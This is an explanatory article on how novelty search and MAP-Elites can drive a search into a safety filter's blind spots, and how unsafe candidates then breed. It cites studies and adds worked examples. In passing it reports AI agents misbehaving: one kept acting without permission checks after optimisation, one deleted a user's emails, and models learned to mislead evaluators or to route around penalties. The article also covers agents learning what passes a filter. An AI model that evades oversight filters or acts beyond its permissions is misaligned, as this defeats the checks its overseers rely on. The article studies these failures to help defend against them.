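# How novelty-seeking search finds the blind spots of built-in safety filters

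## Searching for novelty, and where a safety filter fits in

Open-ended search is an automated process meant to keep producing new and useful candidates with no fixed end point. A candidate is anything the search proposes, such as an image, a prompt, a program or an AI agent design. The approach comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate on computers the way biological evolution continually generates new forms. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to automate parts of their own work, such as designing neural networks.

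Some of these searches include a safety filter, which is a classifier, test or rule meant to keep unsafe candidates out. A search that rewards difference may reach regions the filter was not designed for, keep the unsafe candidates that the filter wrongly accepts there, and use them as starting points for more. Whether this happens depends a good deal on how the search decides what to keep and on when it applies the filter.

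### How the search decides what to keep

Nearly all such systems run the same loop. The program picks one or more existing candidates as parents, alters or combines them to make a new candidate, runs it, measures the result and decides whether to keep it. The candidates it keeps go into an archive, from which it picks later parents. Older systems randomly change a list of numbers to make a new candidate, while many recent ones have a language model rewrite text or code.

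A search ordinarily keeps the candidates that score higher on some objective. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that this rule fails whenever the route to a good solution passes through candidates that score badly. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, which you escape by pushing your fingers together, even though that looks like a step back and pulling them apart looks like progress. In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to cross a maze. A search that rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal got stuck in dead ends near it. A search that ignored the goal and rewarded only new behaviour produced successful robots in significantly fewer trials.

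Rewarding new behaviour requires a way to measure it. The experimenter first chooses a behaviour descriptor, the measured features by which the search decides how different two candidates are. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk, the descriptor can be as simple as the two coordinates of the spot where it ends up, an example from *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The novelty score of a candidate x is then its mean distance to the k members of the archive that lie nearest to it:

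ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest archive member, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. dist is the distance between two behaviour descriptors, and k is a number the experimenter sets by trial. Lehman and Stanley also count the current population among the possible neighbours. With k = 3, a candidate whose nearest neighbours lie at distances 2, 3 and 7 scores 4. A candidate in a crowded region, with neighbours at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, scores 0.2.

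In Lehman and Stanley's version, a candidate enters the archive if its novelty score exceeds a set threshold. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) notes that other implementations add randomly chosen candidates instead. Either way, each addition lowers the novelty of nearby behaviours, so the same behaviour scores lower the next time and the reward shifts towards behaviours the search has not yet tried. The formula includes neither quality nor safety. A two-legged robot scores well for falling over in a new way, until the search has used up the ways of falling and the only new behaviour left is staying upright for a while.

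Pure novelty search is rare in engineering, where people usually want candidates that are different and also good. Quality-diversity search looks for a whole collection of such candidates. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, set out in full. The user picks a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For robot designs, performance might be speed, and the features height and weight. Cutting each feature into intervals gives a grid, with one cell for tall and heavy robots, another for tall and light ones, and so on. The algorithm then runs as follows:

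1. It generates a batch of random candidates, runs each one, and places it in the cell that matches its features. If several fall into one cell, the best performer stays.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the candidate there, sometimes mixing in parts of another.
3. It runs the copy and records its features and its performance.
4. If the matching cell is empty, the copy moves in. If the cell has an occupant, the copy replaces it only by performing better, and the algorithm discards the loser.
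5. It goes back to picking a parent, until the time or computing budget runs out.

MAP-Elites applies novelty pressure, meaning any rule that favours candidates because they differ from those already in the archive, but unlike novelty search it computes no distance score. An empty cell accepts its first candidate however badly it performs, and a slow robot of unusual shape competes only with robots of the same shape. The algorithm picks parents at random from the occupied cells, so the weakest occupant is as likely to have offspring as the strongest. Mouret and Clune describe this as an advantage, because a mutated copy of a candidate in one cell can turn out to be the best candidate yet for a distant cell. They cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than separate searches each devoted to one cell.

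Designers of AI agents have borrowed the idea. In the same spirit, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of agents, including weak but different ones that may serve as stepping stones. As with the finger trap, an agent that solves few tasks today may contain a tool or a way of checking its work that a much better agent will need later, and nobody can tell in advance which weak agent that is. Lehman and Stanley tested this argument on simulated robots, so extending it to language-model agents is an analogy, though a reasonable one. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports that most self-improving agents instead keep a rewrite only if it beats its predecessor on a batch of tasks, which selects for performance alone.

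### What a safety filter can get wrong

A filter can reject a safe candidate or accept an unsafe one. Its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of unsafe candidates it accepts. If testers show a filter 1,000 unsafe candidates and it accepts 20, its miss rate is 2%.

That figure depends on both the filter and the particular 1,000 candidates tested. Suppose 18 of the 20 misses came from one group of 20 similar candidates. The filter would then miss 90% of the candidates inside the group and about 0.2% of those outside it. Such a group is a blind spot, a region of unsafe candidates that the filter reliably accepts. Blind spots are hard to see in an average over a broad test set.

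Candidates are out of distribution when they are unlike the examples on which the filter's developers trained or tested it. The measured miss rate is then little evidence of how often the filter will miss such candidates. The filter may still work, though. A rule that blocks all network access works equally well on unfamiliar programs, and a classifier may err towards caution when its input is unfamiliar.

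### Four places for a filter

In MAP-Elites, a filter could check each candidate after mutation but before the run, or after the run but before the candidate enters the grid. It could also be part of the performance score, or be applied only to the finished grid. The placement determines the information available to the filter and how its mistakes affect the rest of the search.

**Before the run.** A filter here is the only one of the four that can prevent harm during the run, but it has to judge a candidate from its description or proposed actions. In *Heterogeneous Agent Cohorts for Safe Open-Ended Exploration with Runtime Constraint Memory* (2026), a validator checks each tool call that an exploring agent proposes and blocks the ones that break a known constraint or trigger a safety check. The experimenters count blocked calls as "unsafe attempts" and unsafe calls that ran in the sandbox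 as "executed breaches". The separate count is useful because the number of blocked attempts doesn't show how many unsafe calls ran.

**At admission to the archive.** The candidate has already run, so the filter can use the results. *ETA* (2026) describes a robot-control system in which a model may propose updates to its own skills but cannot rewrite the safety rules. The system repeats the original task with the update, tries held-out tasks, and rejects any update that makes safety worse. An unsafe candidate that gets past an admission filter can become a parent. So can one that gets past a pre-run filter, if it also earns a place in the archive.

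An admission test covers only what its designers put into it. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that passing shows compliance with the controls in force at that step, which may leave out things that users need. In an experiment by So and colleagues, an agent's instructions contained four overlapping safeguards against using another person's login details, and the researchers repeatedly proposed deleting one. The gate accepted a deletion if the agent then solved more tasks and showed no new harm on the harm tasks in the batch. In one series it accepted three deletions in a row, because the remaining safeguards still prevented misuse. The final agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the original language model and in 57.5% with a weaker one. Nothing in the experiment rewarded novelty; the safeguards were lost because it selected for task success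 with a harm check that could not detect lost redundancy.

**The filter can be part of the score.** Its output then raises or lowers a candidate's performance score, for instance through a penalty for each sign of danger. The penalty doesn't exclude any candidate outright. In MAP-Elites, a heavily penalised candidate still fills an empty cell, and it can replace a safer occupant if its other merits outweigh the penalty. A graded score also guides the search in small steps, because any change that slightly reduces the penalty counts as an improvement, whether or not the candidate has become safer.

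*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment that used novelty as a barrier rather than a score. AI agents searched for training methods that reduce faults such as sycophancy, and the system would train on a proposal only if a second model rated it sufficiently surprising. The agents could resubmit as often as they liked, but each rejection used up one iteration. The paper says this setup "filters what enters the search rather than changing the objective". The filter tested for novelty, but a safety filter could work the same way. With either kind of filter, agents can still learn something from each rejection about what will pass.

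A filter applied only to the finished archive does not affect which candidates become parents, so the search cannot adapt to its verdicts unless someone reruns the search in light of the results. However, unsafe candidates may have reproduced throughout the run, and discarding them at the end does not remove what their descendants inherited. Scores stored in the archive can also be outdated. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an agent that at first checked its permissions before every protected action but, after optimisation, went on acting when it should not. New tests exposed the fault, but the stored scores could still rank the faulty program above a correct repair. One of the remedies studied in the paper is to refresh those scores before the search resumes.

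### Who raised the worry

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) believed that their paper, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, was the first to examine how open-ended search relates to AI safety. They see a basic tension between creativity and control. In ordinary optimisation, designers score the result they want, but in open-ended search they set incentives for a whole process and hope it produces something good, roughly as a regulator does with an economy. Tight control may prevent the discoveries the search was meant to find, while loose control allows harmful discoveries along with the useful ones.

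They propose a benchmark for what they call selective discovery, which means finding the desirable parts of a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic candidate. The experimenter takes a MAP-Elites grid and gives the search a list of wanted cells and a list of unwanted ones. The search must choose parents so that the wanted cells fill with high-scoring candidates and no high-scoring candidate ever turns up for an unwanted cell. Semantic relations between the cells might help, since a search could avoid the neighbours of a forbidden category. They also suggest a simpler test, in which novelty search has to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall.

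This case does not closely match the claim about filters. The list of unwanted cells is correct by stipulation, so the search has no fallible filter to get past, and the only difficulty is steering it. The crash version is a closer match. To avoid ever running a crash, the search would have to predict which candidates will crash, and that predictor would be a filter applied before the run, with its own miss rate. Ecoffet and colleagues do not pursue this, and they say they have few confident recommendations.

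The fullest statement since then is a position paper first circulated in 2025 and revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue that open-ended systems bring risks of their own, which existing safety methods are unlikely to handle alone. They define a system as open-ended if an observer who stops learning at some moment will always encounter later outputs that are harder to predict, while an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. Such a system is unpredictable by definition, and its safety has to hold over time.

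They put the danger in a formula. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm to expect from an output A, given what the observer knows at time t, and let ε be the most harm that anyone will tolerate. Safety certification fails if there is an output A′ and a later output A* such that

Rₜ(A′) ≤ ε but Rₜ(A*) > ε

The formula describes a system that looks acceptable when judged by one output but later produces another, A*, that is too risky. This is a sound argument against certifying an open-ended system once and leaving it to run. It is a weaker argument against a filter that inspects every candidate, because the estimated risk of A* is high and a filter using that estimate would reject it. A blind spot is a harmful output whose estimated risk is low.

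Other passages of the paper come closer to the filter claim. Sheth and colleagues write that the pursuit of diversity can drive a search into unsafe regions, and that overseers must adapt along with the system because they will keep meeting out-of-distribution outputs. They also mention that language models can learn to mislead their evaluators, and expect open-ended systems to amplify this. These points cover most of the claim but leave out the step in which a wrongly accepted candidate becomes a parent and the search builds on the mistake.

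The paper contains no experiments, and its real-world cases concern other failures. In one, an agent deleted a user's emails after its memory-saving routine dropped the instruction to ask first. That case involved neither novelty-seeking search nor a filter error. Sheth and colleagues also argue from the nature of open-ended exploration that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must worsen the third, but they do not prove it. A filter that stayed accurate on unfamiliar candidates without slowing the search much would be a counterexample.

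## Why rewarding novelty leads a search into a filter's blind spots

Sheth and colleagues left out the step in which a search builds on a filter's mistake. With that step included, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rewarding difference moves the search away from the examples on which developers trained and tested the filter, so the miss rate they measured no longer applies.
2. The search stores the candidates it accepts and forgets those it rejects. The space around the rejected ones stays empty and keeps looking novel.
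3. A wrongly accepted candidate becomes a parent, and its offspring may pass the filter for the same reason it did.
4. A search that continues until it has filled every accepted region will fill the blind spot too.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from experiments with simulated robots, bit strings and game maps. These experiments had no fallible safety filter, so applying their results to filters takes some inference. Some steps are better supported than others.

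### Leaving the range of the filter's tests

A search that rewards novelty makes fewer and fewer candidates like those in the filter's test set, so the miss rate measured on that set becomes less and less informative. According to Lehman and Stanley, the search runs out of simple behaviours first and then has to move on to more complex ones.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people select on it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. They model a regulator who cannot observe the true goal, G, and so permits every state whose score on a proxy, M, reaches some threshold c. A safety filter fits this model well, with G as the candidate's actual safety, M as the filter's estimate of it, and c as the pass mark.

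If M equals G plus random noise, some candidates pass by luck, and those that pass are on average less safe than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. It affects every inexact measure, but its size is predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the noise.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. The measure may be a simplification that worked only within the range its designers observed, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary. In the simplest model of such a change, G is M + x up to a point a, and M + y beyond it. Someone who learned x perfectly from data below a would still be wrong above it, by the difference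 between x and y. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that underreports wind speeds above its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares the two forms to interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

A filter's blind spot in unfamiliar territory is an extremal error, but the search reaches it for a different reason than the one Manheim and Garrabrant describe. In their account, errors occur at extreme values of the proxy because people select for high values. In a filtered novelty search, candidates only have to pass the filter, and the reward for novelty leads the search away from familiar ones. A candidate can therefore have an unremarkable safety score and still lie far outside the filter's tested range. The paper's adversarial form fits less well because it requires an agent whose goals differ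 from the regulator's, and a novelty score involves no such goals.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of optimising a measure depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. With a long tail, optimising the measure can work against the goal, whereas otherwise it might only stop helping. By analogy, a filter that slightly misjudges many candidates is less worrying than one that is usually right but occasionally passes something catastrophic.

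Drift alone doesn't show that the miss rate rises. The filter must also do worse in some region, and the search must reach that region.

### How rejected regions stay novel

An archive holds only some of the candidates that a search encounters. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) uses novelty search to map the behaviours available to a computing system. It keeps a separate database for evaluating the system afterwards, but the search itself uses only the archive. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) also counts the current population in the novelty score. In that case, a rejected candidate could lower the novelty scores of nearby candidates for a generation, but the effect would end once the rejected candidate left the population.

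A small example shows what follows. Put every candidate on a line, with its position as the behaviour descriptor. The archive holds candidates at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The filter rejects anything from 6 to 8, but the truly unsafe range runs from 6 to 9, so the stretch between 8 and 9 is a blind spot. With k = 1, novelty is simply the distance to the nearest archive member. Four possible next candidates compare as follows:

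| Position | Safe? | Filter | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Yes | Accepts | 0.5 | Scores poorly in a crowded region |
| 7 | No | Rejects | 2, if scored | The search forgets it |
| 8.5 | No | Accepts | 3.5 | Enters the archive |
| 9.5 | Yes | Accepts | 4.5 | Enters the archive |

Every later candidate at 7 would also lie 2 from the archive. A possible remedy is to store the first candidate at 7, which would have lowered the score of the candidate at 8.5 from 3.5 to 1.5.

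The safe candidate at 9.5 has the highest score of all, so the search is rewarded for exploring new regions, not for finding harmful candidates. The reward also falls quickly within the blind spot. Once the candidate at 8.5 is in the archive, another unsafe one at 8.8 scores only 0.3. A search that rewarded performance alone would enter the blind spot only if candidates there performed better, and its reward would then continue to favour that region.

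The example leaves out how the search gets from 5 to 8.5. If a mutation can move a candidate by at most one unit, the search never gets there. Offspring can reach values just below 6, but the filter correctly rejects everything from 6 to 8, which keeps the search from reaching the blind spot beyond. With many features instead of one, the search may find a way around the rejected region, but sometimes there is none.

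Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius discuss the same obstacle in *Constrained Novelty Search*. They evolved maps for strategy games and called a map valid if paths connected every base to all the other bases and resources. One of their methods gives invalid maps a novelty score of zero, so they die out. They warn that this can confine a search to a small, isolated region of valid candidates.

Their results also show how many invalid candidates a search for novelty can produce. When novelty search ran without the validity rule and made new maps mainly by combining two parents, its final population of 100 small maps contained about 15 valid ones on average. On large maps, it found a valid map in 34 of 50 runs but usually lost it to invalid maps that looked more different. With the rule in force and mutation as the only way of making new maps, the final population of large maps still contained only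 about 32 valid ones. The other 68 were invalid offspring awaiting replacement. A safety filter with a 1% miss rate that judged 68 unsafe candidates in every generation would let through about two every three generations.

That comparison has limits. The validity test made no mistakes, so the experiment contained no blind spots. Large maps are also fragile, and only about 10 in a million random large maps are valid. Much of the pressure on the boundary therefore came from mutations that broke paths, which would happen even without a reward for novelty.

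### Lineages that jump

Novelty search may also make long jumps in behaviour more common. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* compares five kinds of search on three tasks: a toy problem, a robot in a maze, and a jointed arm that pushes a ball. The researchers ran each search for 1,000 generations and measured how far the behaviour of new individuals lay from that of their parents. When the search rewarded progress towards a goal, this distance fell sharply once the search had reached the goal. Under novelty search, the distance stayed high even after the population had explored all the behaviours within its reach.

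Over many generations, the changing archive favours individuals whose mutations produce widely scattered behaviour. An individual scores well when it lands somewhere sparsely occupied, but that place is less sparse by the time it has offspring, so the offspring do well if they land far away. To measure this tendency, the researchers gave each individual up to 5,000 extra offspring, used only for the measurement, and counted how many grid cells these offspring reached. The offspring of individuals from novelty search reached more cells, and reached them more evenly, than those from the other methods.

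This suggests that, with a filter in place, the search gradually selects lineages that can cross a band of rejected candidates in a single mutation. That is an inference, since none of these experiments included a filter, and one of their results complicates it. When the researchers restarted the population but stopped updating the archive and population used to compute novelty, the wide scatter of offspring did not return. It recovered quickly in a control run with normal updates. A filter that discards rejected candidates similarly prevents the novelty measure from being updated in the rejected region, so selection for long jumps might weaken near that region.

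Not all rewards for difference have this effect. One of the five methods rewarded distance from the whole area explored so far, which drove individuals to the edges of the space and then favoured offspring that stayed there. The paper also explains why novelty search failed in some earlier experiments. Too few offspring reached another novel place for the selection to work, either because the population was small, as in a maze experiment with only 25 individuals, or because most mutations made the robot fall, as in two-legged walking. Novelty search may fail for the same reason on code that breaks after most large edits.

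### When a mistake has offspring

An invented example shows how an unfamiliar region can increase the number of unsafe candidates a filter misses. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidates are unsafe. A filter that misses 1% of unsafe candidates admits 2 of them. If half of the unsafe candidates are in an unfamiliar region where the miss rate is 20%, the filter admits 20 from that region and 1 from elsewhere, or 21 in all. A test set with no examples from that region would still show a miss rate of 1%.

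Suppose next that each admitted candidate leaves, on average, 1.2 unsafe offspring per generation that also pass the filter. Counting the founder and ten generations of descendants, the total is

1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 32

Twenty-one such founders would leave about 675 unsafe candidates in total. This total depends heavily on the figure of 1.2. At 0.8, the lineage shrinks, and a founder accounts for only 5 candidates on average, including itself, however long the search runs.

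The type of error largely determines whether a lineage averages more or fewer than one accepted unsafe offspring per parent in each generation. If the filter errs at random, independently for each candidate, an unsafe parent's acceptance doesn't make its offspring more likely to be accepted. In the familiar region, where the miss rate is 1%, six unsafe offspring per generation yield only 0.06 accepted ones on average, and the lineage almost always ends with its founder. Even at a 20% miss rate, a parent would need six unsafe offspring per generation to average 1.2 accepted ones.

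Systematic errors are different, because some feature of the candidate causes them. A filter might look for a dangerous command under its usual name and miss a program that assembles the name from fragments. Offspring that inherit this trick can also pass the filter. The 20% average then combines candidates that nearly always pass with candidates that nearly never do, and any founder in the archive is probably in the first group. If 60% of a founder's unsafe offspring keep the feature, two unsafe offspring per generation are enough to give an average of 1.2 that keep it.

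Any evolutionary search that reuses accepted candidates can pass on a filter error, even if it selects only for performance. Rewarding novelty changes which errors can spread. For example, MAP-Elites may keep a low-performing unsafe candidate in its own cell and continue to choose it as a parent, whereas a performance-only search would soon drop it.

Novelty pressure also limits the spread. A blind spot that covers five cells can hold at most five candidates, however many offspring are produced. In novelty search, each candidate added to the blind spot lowers the reward for later ones. Growth at 1.2 per generation can therefore occur only in the early stage, before the blind spot fills up.

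### Filling every accepted region

The last step has the best theoretical support. MAP-Elites fills an empty cell with the first candidate that belongs there. In *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Bossek and Sudholt (2023) studied a simple version of the algorithm with this rule, in which the candidates are strings of n zeros and ones, sorted into cells by how many ones they contain. They proved that with a separate cell for each number of ones, the expected time to fill every cell is at most of the order of n² log n evaluations.

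The bound holds for every measure of performance. Poor performance therefore doesn't keep the search from finding a blind spot, if the blind spot has a cell to itself and the search can reach it. Someone who selected only for performance could reasonably hope that candidates that are both useless and dangerous would never survive. The clearest change from rewarding novelty is that such candidates can survive.

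The long-run behaviour of novelty search also suggests that it would reach a filter's blind spots. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, model it as eventually resembling uniform random sampling of the behaviour space, and they checked the model against a classic experiment. If the line in the earlier example ran from 0 to 10, the accepted stretches would total 8 units, including the blind spot's 1 unit. If the model carried over to a search with a filter, about an eighth of the accepted candidates would eventually lie in the blind spot, even if ordinary random candidates almost never landed there.

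Filling every cell is much weaker than finding every candidate. A middle cell in Bossek and Sudholt's grid contains an enormous number of strings, and their theorem does not identify which one ends up there. If a blind spot shares its cell with safe candidates, the search may never keep a candidate from it. For example, *DEI* (2026) evolves small programs that battle inside a simulated memory and sorts them by two features. One combines code length with survival time, and the other measures how much of the memory a program touches. In a search of this kind, a harmful program with ordinary values for both features would land in a cell that probably has an occupant already. It would have to outperform that occupant to enter, with no help from novelty.

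The proof also assumes that no filter keeps cells empty. Bossek and Sudholt's results for wider cells suggest that crossing a wide gap can take far longer than filling neighbouring cells. If each cell covers k different numbers of ones, a mutation may have to flip k bits at once to reach the next cell. For strings of 99 bits and an average of one flipped bit per mutation, their bound, leaving out constant factors, is about 43,000 evaluations at k = 2 and about 410 million at k = 5. They also proved that the true time grows at the same rate as the bound for at least one simple measure of performance. A band of rejected candidates poses a similar problem, because the search has to cross it in one mutation.

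### When unsafe candidates also perform well

Most practical systems reward performance as well as novelty, and rewarding performance can draw a search toward the region that a filter is meant to exclude. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "nearest unblocked strategy". If an AI system ranks X highest and its designers penalize X, the next-best option may be a very similar X′ that escapes the penalty.

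Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI system whose goal is human happiness. The system plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to an unlisted drug, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and later to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each patch blocks the previous plan, but whenever new options become available, the system finds another plan just outside the ban.

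According to Arbital, the pattern arises only when the search may find X′ for the same reason it favoured X, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every near-equivalent, and the designers cannot specify exactly what they value. Tic-tac-toe is not rich enough, because its board has only nine squares and a ban on the centre leaves no unnoticed square that works almost like it.

Pure novelty search meets only part of this description. On the line, a candidate at 8.1, just past the filter's ban, has a novelty score of 3.1, while the safe one at 9.5 scores 4.5, so novelty alone doesn't keep the search close to the ban. If we add a performance measure that peaks at 7.5 and falls off evenly on both sides, the best accepted candidate lies just above 8, inside the blind spot. Quality-diversity search can combine the two effects. The first unsafe candidate enters the empty cell because nothing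 else is there, and competition on performance then replaces it with better-performing ones.

The pressure toward blind spots is stronger when the filter's output is part of the performance score, because the search then directly rewards the filter's errors. Researchers evolved images to score highly with image classifiers and obtained pictures that the classifiers confidently but wrongly accepted. A filter that only accepts or rejects gives no extra reward for passing by a wide margin.

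A commenter on the Arbital page replies that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design looks doomed from the start. That seems too optimistic for open-ended search, where adding a check to an existing loop is an obvious and easy precaution. The Arbital page favours systems that work only within categories people have actively approved, rather than anywhere they haven't banned. Restricting an open-ended search this way would prevent many of the discoveries that people wanted from it. Ecoffet and colleagues identified this tension between creativity and control.

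### Objections

Much of the practical evidence that automated searches find filter errors comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for inputs that make a system fail. A red-teaming search is rewarded for each failure, which favors returning to whatever worked, whereas novelty search gets no reward for an error itself. This is a strong objection to using red-teaming results to estimate how often novelty search will fool a filter, although they can show that a blind spot exists and that a search can reach it. How often an ordinary novelty search will reach it depends on the blind spot's size, its distance from the archive and the available mutations. The objection is much weaker when unsafe candidates perform better or when the filter contributes to the score.

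Many recent systems use a language model to write each new candidate. Such a search may drift less than one that changes numbers at random, because the model's proposals tend to resemble things people have already written. But the model's training data is usually much broader than the filter's, so a proposal that is ordinary for the model can be unlike the examples the filter was trained on. Some designs also discourage familiar proposals. The automated researchers described earlier could train on an idea only if a second model rated it surprising enough. Still, if the language model never proposes anything in the filter's blind spot, a reward for novelty will not put candidates there.

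Computing budgets are a more immediate limit. The theorems describe what happens eventually, but a real search may stop after a few dozen agents if each takes a lot of compute to evaluate. In the invented count above, the filter accepted 21 unsafe candidates out of 10,000 candidates in total. At that rate, a run of 80 candidates has about a 15% chance of admitting at least one unsafe candidate, compared with under 2% if the filter had a uniform miss rate of 1%. A team running one short search can reasonably give the fourth step little weight. But 100 such runs would evaluate 8,000 candidates and, at the same rate, admit about 17 unsafe ones.

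### When the argument holds

To enter the archive, an unsafe candidate needs a blind spot in the filter that the available mutations can reach within the budget. Rewarding novelty makes this more likely only if the behaviour descriptor separates the blind spot from regions the search has already filled. If the descriptor gives safe and unsafe candidates similar values, only higher performance can make the search favour the unsafe ones. An exact rule, such as a block on all network access, removes the problem only if candidates have no other way to cause the same harm.

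For unsafe candidates to accumulate, the search must also choose the wrongly accepted ones as parents, and their offspring must inherit whatever got them past the filter. Each must leave more than one accepted unsafe descendant on average, at least until the blind spot is full. If the search forgets rejected candidates, the region around a rejection looks emptier than it is, which raises the reward for landing in a blind spot nearby. Unsafe candidates can accumulate without this forgetting, because a search that remembers every rejection can still jump into a region where it has never had one.

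## Evolved images that image classifiers wrongly accepted

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, put a fallible classifier inside the search, which none of the experiments behind the four-step argument did. They bred pictures with MAP-Elites, let an image classifier score each one, and filled archives with pictures that people could not recognise but the classifier labelled with near certainty. They write that they had hoped for recognisable images, so they were not attacking the classifier. They had some reason for this hope, since people had already bred recognisable images with the same kind of image-generating program.

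### Breeding pictures for a classifier

The researchers used two neural networks. AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes such as starfish, baseball and many breeds of dog. LeNet was trained to recognize handwritten digits using MNIST's 60,000 training images. For each image, a network gives every class a confidence, and these add up to 100%. On ordinary test images, AlexNet's top label was wrong 42.6% of the time, close to the best of its day, and LeNet's was wrong 0.94% of the time.

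The archive had one cell per class, and the classifier's confidence was the only performance score. A new image replaced the current one in every cell where the classifier gave it higher confidence for that cell's class, so one image could take several cells at once. In the analogy to safety filters, "is a starfish" corresponds to "is safe", and an image that the classifier wrongly accepts as a starfish corresponds to an unsafe candidate that the filter misses.

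The researchers stored images in two ways. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, with 784 shades of grey for a digit and 196,608 numbers for a 256-by-256 colour picture (three per pixel). The search starts from random static and changes the numbers independently, so the images tend to stay irregular.

The pattern encoding instead stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network, that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The program runs it once for every pixel. A bell-shaped function inside the network makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine wave makes it repeat. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture, for instance by covering it in stripes. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had used this encoding to breed pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some of those pictures to AlexNet,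 its top label was often related to the name the breeder had chosen.

### What evolved

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | Pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images of static for all ten digits, each accepted by the digit classifier, LeNet, with at least 99.99% confidence. The pattern encoding produced strokes and bars instead, but nothing a person would read as a digit. Images for 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and images for 2 a horizontal bar in the lower half.

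Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small, so they repeated the experiment with ImageNet. Static worked much less well there but still reached 99% confidence in 45 of the 1,000 classes. The pattern encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% in a quarter of the generations, compared with 86.7% for real photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly. A confidence threshold would therefore have helped little, because one strict enough to reject half of the evolved pictures would also have rejected more than half of those photographs.

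The poor result for static is due more to the search than to the network. In *SPOOF* (2025), a simple search that works directly on pixels consistently found nearly empty images that several classifiers misclassified with high confidence. When one search misses a blind spot, another may still find it.

The pictures shared features with the objects named in their labels. The starfish picture had the blue of water and the orange of the animal, the baseball picture had red stitching on white, and the remote control picture had a grid of buttons. Many pictures repeated a single element, and in many of these, removing some of the copies lowered the network's confidence a little. Someone who knows the label can often see what the network responded to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) goes further, arguing that people can often predict how a machine will label such an image, though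 there may be images they cannot decipher. "Unrecognisable" therefore means that a person would not come up with the label unprompted. The distinction matters little for a safety filter, because a program with a few features typical of safe programs may still be dangerous.

Evolved images were least successful at fooling AlexNet in the dog and cat classes, which are far more numerous in ImageNet than, say, car classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations and don't choose between them. AlexNet was trained on more images of these animals, so it may have learned to recognize them better. Or an image with the features of a Japanese spaniel may also raise the confidence for a Blenheim spaniel, and because the total is fixed at 100%, neither gets a high score. The first explanation would suggest that more training data makes a classifier harder to fool. The second would not apply to a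 filter with only two classes, safe and unsafe.

### Why a classifier can be confident about static

Clune told Nautilus about a year later that he didn't think anyone understood the cause very well. The paper's leading hypothesis is that AlexNet and LeNet accept these images because they are discriminative models, which learn p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X. Such a model divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each class. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, but the boundaries extend through all of it, so the region for "starfish" may be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish.

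Such a model's confidence depends on an image's distance from the boundary, not its similarity to known examples. For instance, a hypothetical classifier might have one feature, s, with a boundary at s = 0 and a confidence of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the real examples of a class all lie between s = 1 and s = 3, they get confidences between 73% and 95%. An image at s = 10 resembles none of them but gets 99.995%. A search that rewards confidence will therefore keep increasing s beyond the range of the real examples. The repeated elements in the evolved pictures fit this account, because extra copies push a feature beyond the values found in photographs.

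A generative model learns the joint probability p(y, X), from which one can also compute p(X), the probability of coming across such an image at all. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that fooling images would have a low p(X), and that a system could discount its confidence accordingly. The discounting is essential. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and that a patch of static has probability 10⁻¹² under "lion" and 10⁻¹⁶ under "library". Bayes' rule gives

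p(lion | X) = 10⁻¹² / (10⁻¹² + 10⁻¹⁶) ≈ 99.99%

A generative model that reported only this figure would be as wrong as AlexNet. The warning lies in the tiny size of both probabilities.

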